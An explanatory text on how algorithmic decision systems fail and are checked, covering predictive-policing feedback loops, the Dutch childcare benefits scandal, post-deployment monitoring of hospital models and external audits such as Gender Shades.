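Selective labels do more damage when an organisation uses them to choose whom to examine next. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups have broken a rule, and an agency checks 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. It finds about 45 violations in A and 5 in B. If it divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to the cases found, group A gets 900 again. As long as each round finds the expected number of cases, the 9-to-1 split will continue indefinitely, even though both groups break the rule at the same rate. The agency's mistake here is to compare the number of cases instead of the number of cases per check, which is about 5% for both groups.

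Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a formal version of this loop. Each day one officer goes to area A or area B, with a probability proportional to the crimes already on record there. If the officer finds a crime, it joins the record. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the recorded crimes and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from area A is then

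$$\frac{\lambda_A n_A}{\lambda_A n_A+\lambda_B n_B}.$$

The past record appears in this formula alongside the crime rate, because it determines where the officer goes.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, area A's long-run share of patrols is random, with a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If A starts with 45 recorded crimes and the other area with 5, A's share averages 90% and typically lands within about four percentage points of that. If each area starts with one, every split is equally likely. The split depends on which crimes happen to be recorded early, and no amount of further patrolling shows that the crime rates are the same.

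When the two areas' crime rates differ, even as slightly as 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. A fair division would give that area about 52%. The shift can take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation, if both areas start with equal records, the quieter one's record would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its original size before the other area got 90% of the patrols. It would happen much faster if old records dropped out, as they do in software that trains on recent data.

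Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols. When each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, the simulated police were sending all patrols there within 1,000 days. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error. With equal weight on reports and police discoveries, the formula for the version without disappearing records gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. That result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate in both areas, which the researchers doubt.

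They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right shares. These are all simulations, so they show how the fault can arise but don't measure how many people police wrongly stopped because of it.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers find in each area, in proportion to how often they patrol it. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the software drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With 45 crimes found in A and 5 in B, this leaves 4.5 in each. The correction worked in the simulations, but it requires some patrols in every area and assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either one.

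### Predictions that come true because people act on them

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

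Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUROC. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to rank patients better than before. The hospital acted on the model's prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and this made the prediction more accurate.

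The proof covers a simple case in which doctors treat either everyone or no one before they start using the model. The model then divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, and doctors treat only those whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group contains some people with the outcome and some without. In this case, the AUROC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. The new policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting or treats a group that the treatment harms. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so even excellent external validation does not protect against this harm.

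A change in AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on what doctors did before.

| Whom doctors treat after the model arrives | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
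| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

When doctors respond to a model's warning and treat a patient in time, the patient no longer has the bad outcome the model predicted, so the model's AUROC can drop. A hospital that withdraws the model because of this drop might lose a tool that saves lives.

Calibration is more informative here. The model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has had no effect on outcomes, because either treatment didn't change or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. But a hospital may mistake the gap for ordinary drift and retrain the model. The new version would predict 20%, match the new data perfectly and support the decision not to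 treat. By then, recent records would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital couldn't use them to see what radiotherapy could do.

It is unclear how often this happens. In most hospitals, doctors already treat some patients and not others, a situation the proof doesn't cover. The researchers varied the strength of the treatment and other quantities within plausible ranges and found harmful cases in which the AUROC rose by more than 0.1, so the effect doesn't require extreme assumptions. They also give a real example with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients who are likely to do badly, but they don't document injuries from this practice.

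### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from about a third for high earners to 96% for low earners. It pays in advance and settles the final amount afterwards, so parents can end up owing money. From 2011, the government focused increasingly on catching fraud, and in 2013 the benefits office of the tax authority began using a machine learning model to choose which applications to check.

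*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the model worked. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. A new application's score was closer to 1 the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, and the office said that it also checked practically everything above 0.8. The staff could not see why the model had given an application a high score.

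The model used several dozen inputs. The official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance from home to the childcare centre, how often the applicant had moved house and how many outstanding debts they had to the authorities. Another input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority says the model used citizenship from 2013, and its use is documented from March 2016 to October 2018. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and lacking Dutch citizenship could not by itself produce a high score.

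Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens nevertheless found the use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. The government argued that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rejects this. Amnesty is right, because a score that changes when an applicant isn't Dutch depends on nationality. The government later wrote to the lower house of parliament that the model most often selected people who were single, had low incomes and lacked Dutch nationality.

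The model may also have reinforced its own choices. The office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. If many of these came from cases the model had selected, it would have learned most about the kinds of people it already scored as high risk. If outstanding debts also raised the score, a family ordered to repay money became more likely to face another check. But neither effect has been measured, and citizenship did not become steadily more predictive, as a self-reinforcing loop might have made it. The office removed that input in 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

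A high score could delay a family's payment and lead to a request for documents, but the worst harm came from what officials did next. According to Amnesty, the office could reclaim everything a family had received and stop future payments because of a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs. Staff could label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If those parents owed more than €3,000, the office assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. It also repeatedly refused to tell parents what they had done wrong. The office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

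Officials also discriminated without using the model. When they suspected 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality of fraud, they searched a database for the 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated them all.

Tens of thousands of families suffered consequences that included debt, eviction, illness and divorce. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though this figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

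It is not clear how many of these families the model selected, and Amnesty explicitly does not attribute all the harm to it. The model cast suspicion on families unfairly and gave no reasons to the staff who had to judge the cases. Under the repayment rules, suspicion or a small mistake was enough to ruin a family. With a fairer model, the same rules would have ruined other families instead, whereas milder rules would have left most wrongly selected parents facing only a delay and some paperwork. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* reports the inquiry's conclusion that all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens.

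### The same rejection everywhere

Someone wrongly rejected by one bank can apply to another, and if the second bank grants the loan, it will find out that the first was mistaken. But if both banks use the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the second is likely to reject the person too, and the mistake stays hidden. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three. If they share a model and a threshold, 20% are. Each bank's own error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference.

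Sharing systems is common because few organisations can afford to build their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives the example of US federal agencies that use the same service to screen résumés.

Two organisations can also make similar errors without using the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested this on standard fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for whole groups, so comparing average error rates by race or sex could miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), and depended on how it was adapted. These benchmark results don't establish how many real applicants have been rejected by every employer or lender, and later work has focused more on whether monoculture is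 harmful in principle.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each organisation on its own. Suppose one of three applicants is much better than the others, and two firms hire one person each. An algorithm ranks her first half the time and second a quarter of the time. If both firms use it, they hire its top two, so one of them gets her 75% of the time. If each firm instead has its own recruiter, the first picks her only 45% of the time. When he passes her over, the second chooses between the remaining two and picks her 60% of the time. One of the firms then gets her 78% of the time, because the second recruiter doesn't rely on the first one's judgment.

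Variety isn't always better, though. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that many different algorithms could be combined into one that performs at least as well as they did separately, and often better. This is a good answer to the worry about accuracy, but a person whom the combined algorithm gets wrong still has nowhere else to apply. Monoculture also removes the disagreement that makes it possible to learn about rejected people. If every lender follows the same model, none of them lends to the applicants it rejects, so nobody learns which of those applicants would have repaid.

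### Deliberately ignoring the model

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions without the model. A welfare office can check some claimants at random, and a bank can approve a few applicants whom its model would reject. A hospital can randomly choose which doctors use the model, then compare the two groups' patient outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best way to show that a model is safe to use.

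The Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) goes further in *Principes voor profilering* (2026), calling on the government to stop data-driven profiling and to check people at random or check everyone. It argues that the data reflect past selective checks and that agencies often can't show that profiling is as efficient as they claim. But where a model does find more violations than random selection, replacing it with random checks means finding fewer of them. If 20% of a model's selections turn out to be violations, compared with 5% of random ones, moving 100 checks to random selection would find about 15 fewer violations.

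Random checks also burden honest people. To estimate a 5% violation rate to within one percentage point, an agency needs to check about 1,800 people in each group, and about 1,710 of them will have done nothing wrong. Targeted checks burden innocent people too, but they repeatedly fall on the same groups, so random selection spreads the burden more fairly.

Random decisions are harder to justify when they can do serious damage. If a bank lends to 50 applicants whom its model rejected and 15 default, the bank learns about the model's errors, but those 15 people have debts they can't pay. If a court releases a defendant it believes to be dangerous, it may endanger a stranger who never agreed to take part in a test. Detaining people at random to test a model would be indefensible. For bail, comparing strict and lenient judges is more acceptable because those judges already make different decisions.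 Organisations can also limit random decisions to borderline cases, where a mistake usually does less harm, but they then learn little about the people with the worst scores.

Withholding a model from patients is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps. In the MetroHealth sepsis trial, more patients died in the group whose alerts staff could not see. That may have been chance, but if the alerts did save lives, some patients died because staff could not see theirs. Without such a trial, though, a hospital could unknowingly keep using a model that causes deaths.

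Random selection does not correct a bad label. *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects to treating random samples as ground truth for risk profiles, and the Dutch case gives one reason why. If officials treat a missing signature as fraud, they will record it as fraud in a random check too. Parents selected at random would also have faced the same repayment rules, so an agency would have to make the consequences of a check less severe before it could fairly check people it had no reason to suspect.

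## Monitoring a model in use

Random checks can give an organisation outcomes for cases that its model did not select. Monitoring compares these outcomes and the organisation's other records with the model's expected behaviour for as long as the model is in use. Much of the work involves logs, charts and support tickets.

### From a log entry to the off switch

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, uses 17 algorithms that its own radiology teams developed. Most of them outline or measure organs or improve image quality, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff monitor these algorithms, an effort that began in earnest in spring 2024.

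Software logs each run, along with whether it produced an output, the scanner settings and the patient's demographics. For four of the algorithms, radiologists also click to accept an output, send it for correction or reject it. For three, Mayo keeps the outlines that people have corrected, so staff can measure how far off the algorithm was.

Software checks the algorithms every day and emails IT staff if one crashes or uses too much memory. Every week, the team compares run counts, failures and scanner settings with their expected ranges. An alert is triggered if, for example, a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the range seen before. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm and its users' feedback. Anyone who sees a wrong output can file a ticket, and IT staff then look for the cause.

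This system caught several faults:

- Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres dropped to zero. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them.
- Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm also dropped to zero, after changes to the technical architecture. Mayo already had an alternative, so it withdrew the algorithm.
- An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck crashed more and more often during 2024. Each ticket looked like a separate problem, but the annual review traced the crashes to large images with thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner. Without the algorithm's outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Staff stopped sending it such images while they developed a new model.

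In each case the algorithm produced no output, which is easy to detect by counting outputs. Mayo relies mainly on people to notice outputs that look normal but are wrong. Counting also works badly for rarely used algorithms. Three of the 17 run only three or four times a week, and an algorithm that averages three runs a week would have none in about one week in twenty by chance.

An alarm is of little use unless somebody has the authority to act on it. According to the IHI, a non-profit that works on health care quality, some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. DiMe, a digital medicine society, recommends a named steward for each model and a plan for pausing, recalibrating and, as a last step, retiring it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) advises hospitals to define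 failure in advance and to plan how they would remove a system safely, including if its supplier goes out of business. Defining failure in advance makes it harder to dismiss a bad month as chance. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford Health Care, ties monitoring to decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission.

### Comparing inputs with a baseline

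The quickest checks compare the model's recent inputs with earlier ones, because they don't require anyone to know the right answers. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides the values of an input into bands. If $e_i$ is the share of baseline patients in band $i$ and $a_i$ the share of recent patients, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

The PSI is zero if the shares are identical. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These limits don't depend on the number of patients. With ten bands and 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

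A two-sample test does take numbers into account. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of several that Mayo uses, finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares $F$ in the two periods:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{baseline}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)|.$$

With $n$ patients in one period and $m$ in the other, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$. This threshold is 0.06 for 1,000 patients in each period but 0.006 for 100,000, so a large hospital will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

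Tests on one input at a time also miss changes in how inputs combine. A more serious limitation is that a change in the inputs is not the same as a change in the model's accuracy. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for the two separately.

### Tracking calibration

Once outcomes are known, the simplest calibration check divides the number of actual cases by the number the model predicted. If $y_i$ is 1 for a patient who had the outcome and 0 for one who did not, and $p_i$ is the predicted risk, the ratio is

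$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the total is right. The table applies both checks to the earlier example of a sepsis model at a hospital where 20% of patients had a fever at release.

| Change since release | PSI for fever | Actual / predicted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Half of patients have a fever (covariate shift) | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis becomes twice as common (label shift) | 0.01 | 1.8 |
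| A virus causes most fevers (concept drift) | 0 | 0.4 |

The PSI triggers an alarm only in the first case, where the predicted risks are still correct. It stays at zero in the last case, where the predicted risks for patients with a fever are wrong. In all three cases, the calibration ratio correctly shows whether the predicted risks are accurate, but only after the outcomes are known. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as when risks are too high for some patients and too low for others. The calibration slope that Kopanitsa tracked can reveal some of these errors.

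Drift alarms and calibration ratios can both miss a shortcut that was there from the start. In the two-hospital example, the third hospital used no metal markers, so the model that relied on them gave every patient there a risk of 10%, and 10% of them were ill. The inputs never changed after release, so a drift alarm would not have gone off. The calibration ratio would have been 1.0, even though the model could not tell ill patients from healthy ones.

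The hospital could have found that the markers were missing by comparing its scans with the training data instead of with its own first months of use, provided someone had recorded the markers. That comparison would not reveal a shortcut based on a clue that is just as common at the new hospital, as antibiotic orders probably are. To detect that kind of shortcut, a hospital has to count the cases the model misses and compare the result with a fixed standard rather than with the model's past performance.

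### A running count of errors

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence of a change case by case, so nobody has to choose a date for the test in advance. Take a model that should find 80% of true cases, and a hospital that wants an alarm if this falls to 70%. Each confirmed case changes the score $C$:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is $\ln(0.3/0.2)\approx 0.41$ if the model missed case $t$ and $\ln(0.7/0.8)\approx -0.13$ if it found it. Misses push the score up and correct detections pull it down, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes a limit $h$.

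By a rough calculation, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once every 830 confirmed cases and detects a fall to 70% after about 80 cases on average. Lowering the limit to 2 cuts the average detection time to about 48 cases but gives a false alarm about once every 240.

A CUSUM chart can catch a slow decline as well as a sudden one, whatever the cause. But it cannot detect a model that was never good enough if the hospital sets the expected rate from the model's early results. If the model had always found 70% of cases and the hospital took 70% as normal, the chart would stay flat. The hospital can avoid this by setting the expected rate from the manufacturer's claim.

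### How long detection takes

A fixed test shows how many cases a hospital needs. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of noticing a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the number of confirmed cases is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 137.$$

If the model assesses 50 patients a day and 2% of them have the illness, the hospital sees one true case a day and needs 137 days to collect 137 cases. If doctors need another 30 days to confirm each diagnosis, the hospital can run the test after about five and a half months. In the first 137 days, the model will have missed about 14 patients it would have found before its performance declined.

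The calculation treats the original 80% as known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate that too, it needs about 293 cases from before the decline and 293 from after.

A decline that affects only one tenth of patients is much harder to notice. If the illness is equally common among them, a true case appears every ten days and the test takes 1,370 days, or almost four years. Many hospitals will have replaced the model or the scanner by then. Checking all patients together doesn't help much, because a fall of ten percentage points in a tenth of cases lowers overall sensitivity by only one point.

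Finding the missed cases can also take a lot of work. If the hospital's records do not show who turned out to be ill, staff would have to examine about 6,850 patients to find 137 true cases. Reviewing only the patients the model flagged takes far less work and gives the PPV, but it cannot show how many ill patients the model missed.

Some methods try to flag unreliable results without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI describes one for software that detects bleeding in the brain. A group of other models assesses each patient's scan as well, and doctors get a warning when confidence in the result is low. But if the other models learned the same shortcut as the software, they may agree with its wrong answer.

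### When the alert changes the outcome

Successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. For example, a model might correctly give each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a bad outcome. Doctors see the scores and treat 60 of the patients, which halves the risk for those 60. The hospital then records 28 bad outcomes instead of 40, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

One response is to check only the 40 untreated patients. Sixteen of them have the bad outcome, which matches the expected 40%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is valid only under certain conditions. Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their AUROC or overall error rate would be misleading. Comparing patients with the same score avoids that problem, as long as doctors choose whom to treat based only on the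 score or other information the analysis accounts for.

Doctors usually notice things that nobody records, however. If they treat the patients who look worst, the 40 left untreated might have a true risk of only 30%. Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring can still work if this gap stays constant. Let $q$ be the model's score, $Y(0)$ the outcome a patient would have without the extra treatment, and $A=0$ mean that the patient did not get it. The gap is

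$$h(q)=E[Y(0)\mid q]-E[Y(0)\mid q,\,A=0].$$

If $h(q)$ is always ten percentage points, a rise from 30% to 40% among untreated patients still reflects a real rise of ten points among all patients with that score. But if doctors come to trust the model more and change whom they treat, the gap changes, which can cause a false alarm or hide a real decline. Greater trust also leaves fewer high-risk patients untreated, so detection may take longer.

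The usual correction for selective labels is to reweight the untreated patients, which requires knowing how likely each patient was to be treated. Feng and colleagues consider the correction unreliable because that likelihood shifts as doctors' trust in the model changes.

They tested their own method, a form of CUSUM chart, on past data for a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm about an unchanged version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But retraining is not always safe. In the radiotherapy example, it would have made a harmful policy look correct.

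A hospital can avoid the distortion by hiding the model's predictions from doctors. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software that Stanford used to run twelve models silently, recording their predictions without affecting care. Once a model is live, only patients whose doctors do not see its score have outcomes unaffected by it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that a hospital has to make different assumptions depending on whether it uses ordinary records or experimental data. It also questions whether average performance is the best thing to monitor, since a hospital may care more about limiting how many patients a faulty model affects.

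### How many US hospitals monitor their models

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals that had adopted machine learning models monitored them after release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study but applies the figure to all US hospitals. It also states that most of the hospitals that monitored their AI lacked continuous drift detection. That claim does not come from the 2025 study, whose survey did not ask about drift.

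The American Hospital Association ran that survey, and about half of hospitals responded. It asked what share of a hospital's predictive models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" using local data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the answers for hospitals with predictive AI in their record systems. Of these hospitals, 58% reported that all or most of their models had been checked, and 79% reported that at least a few had. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said none.

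In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey and got 53.3% for most or all models. They also counted hospitals whose models were not connected to the record system.

The share of hospitals that continuously monitor most of their models is probably below 58%, because hospitals reported on themselves and a single evaluation a month after installation would count as a yes. The reported share was 62% for hospitals in larger systems and 38% for independent ones. About three-quarters of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating models, which could bring in more expertise but also leave it unclear who should act.

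The survey is also becoming dated. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The most common type, used at 73% of hospitals, was software that writes notes from recordings of appointments. No single later outcome proves a note right or wrong, so the calibration and error charts described here are hard to apply to notes.

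Manufacturers usually don't plan for monitoring either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools included a plan for surveillance after release.

### A trial run in two NHS trusts

Many hospitals buy their models and cannot build a programme like Mayo's. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a shared alternative at two trusts in the UK's National Health Service. FAMOS analyses images inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

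The researchers ran 1,462 old chest X-rays through two commercial products to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. FAMOS monitored three things that can be measured without a confirmed diagnosis: unusual images, changes in how often each product reported each finding, and how often human readers agreed with the products.

For the findings, the researchers used CUSUM charts designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive output. If $p_t$ is the chance of a positive output expected from the patient's age and sex, and $y_t$ is 1 for a positive output and 0 for a negative one, each image adds this amount to the chart for a doubling:

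$$w_t=y_t\ln 2-\ln(1+p_t).$$

Four charts signalled a change, including one for a product that had begun to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and about four would signal a change by chance alone. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their signals may be false alarms.

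FAMOS also flagged 78 of 898 images at one trust as unusual, and most of these had problems such as poor positioning. The researchers had set the threshold slightly above the level that 90% of those same images fell below, so FAMOS would have flagged nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality. The number flagged is therefore little evidence of how many images were poor.

At the other trust, readers' agreement with the products rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the fitted model, although no individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit. The rise could reflect growing automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the products were right. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it lacked confirmed diagnoses.

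The study showed that such a system can run inside hospitals. The researchers did not introduce a known fault to see whether an alarm followed, so the study did not show that FAMOS would catch a harmful one. The platform also deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so they could analyse the images and findings from only one trust. A hospital that needs 137 days to notice a decline would have to keep its data much longer than 30 days.

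### Costs and false alarms

A team that tests 20 inputs every week at the 5% significance level should expect an average of one false alarm a week even if nothing changes. If each takes two hours to investigate, the team will spend about 100 hours a year on false alarms for one model, and it may develop alert fatigue. The IHI says that meaningful monitoring takes a lot of resources and that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to do it comprehensively. Luis and colleagues did not study what FAMOS would cost.

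The benefit of monitoring depends on how often models fail and how long those failures would otherwise last. In the worked example, a fall in sensitivity that nobody noticed for a year would lead the model to miss about 36 more patients. Acting after 167 days would prevent about 20 of those misses. That would easily justify 100 hours of work if the illness is dangerous and such declines are common. But nobody has good figures for how common they are, and neither the Mayo report nor the FAMOS study measured whether monitoring improved patients' health.

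Basic monitoring is still well justified, because counting runs and failures takes little work and Mayo found real faults that way. Calibration checks are also easy where the records already contain the outcome. Drift alarms on dozens of inputs are harder to justify unless a team limits them to changes it would act on, such as a new scanner. Staff time is probably better spent confirming diagnoses for a sample of patients, including some the model did not flag.

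A small hospital with one confirmed case a week would need more than two and a half years to notice the decline in the example. If the decline affected ten such hospitals using the same model, they could notice it in about 14 weeks by combining their results. A fault at only one hospital would be harder to detect in the combined results, so each hospital would still need to check that its data reach the model correctly.

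## Audits by people outside the team

The organisation that chose a model usually monitors it, and its staff mainly find the kinds of fault they have decided to count. An audit is a separate examination of a model against a stated standard. Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that a model trained on costs underrated how ill Black patients were. Neither group worked for the company that made the model it examined.

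### How an audit proceeds

Auditors first state the harm they are looking for, because it determines which error rate they need. For investigations of innocent people, they need the share of innocent people the model flags, and for missed illnesses, the share of ill patients it misses. They then collect the model's outputs and the true outcomes for the same people, and compare error rates between groups. Differences are harder to detect in small groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 10%, auditors need about 680 people in each group.

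A gap in error rates between groups can come from a shortcut, a bad label or poor photographs, so auditors test these explanations one at a time, for example by comparing only photographs of similar quality. After the developer repairs the model, the auditors repeat the original comparison. They should also recheck the groups that had low error rates before, since a repair that helps one group can increase errors for another.

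Auditors who can see only a system's outputs can submit test cases whose answers they know. This needs no help from the developer, but it covers only the cases they can supply and reveals little about causes. Auditors who have records of real people's scores and outcomes can measure errors among the people the model affects. If they have the model itself, they can change one input, leave the rest alone and see how the score changes, but they still need records of outcomes to calculate an error rate.

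### Gender Shades and its follow-up

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female, using only the services' outputs. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection for testing face software, were darker-skinned women. So they built a new test set of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that each service mislabelled in spring 2017.

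| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the PPV, but they are consistent with each other only as shares of each group.) If IBM's service had had these error rates on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error would have been about 5%, and its poor performance on darker-skinned women would have been easy to miss.

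The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African photographs, which were of good quality and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in this group and nobody else, so photo quality is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not see the training data, so they could only suggest that it contained too few faces like those the services got wrong. The study did not measure whether the errors harmed anyone.

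*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The paper also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. These mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women respectively, about as many as the three named companies' services had a year earlier.

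The publicity plausibly caused the improvement, since the largest gains came where the audit had found the largest errors. But the comparison can't establish that named companies improved more than unnamed ones, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017. Their services might have improved just as much from a worse start.

### Current government tests of face recognition

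Police use face recognition software to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that compares each algorithm's errors by age, sex and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. It then reports the lowest and highest false match rates among the groups and the ratio between them.

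When an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, often one of them is badly lit, and a better camera can help. But false matches between different people vary by group even when the pictures are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups.

In a police search that included 100,000 photographs of people from one group, NIST's overall rate would produce about three false candidates, and a rate ten times higher would produce about 30.

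The best current algorithms have very small differences between groups, as Biometric Update reported, but a particular police force may not be using one of them. Slides by Grother, a NIST researcher, describe broad, lasting gains in one developer's algorithms between 2017 and 2026 and list the continued use of old versions as a risk. A police force would therefore have to check which version it has.

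### Rotterdam's welfare model

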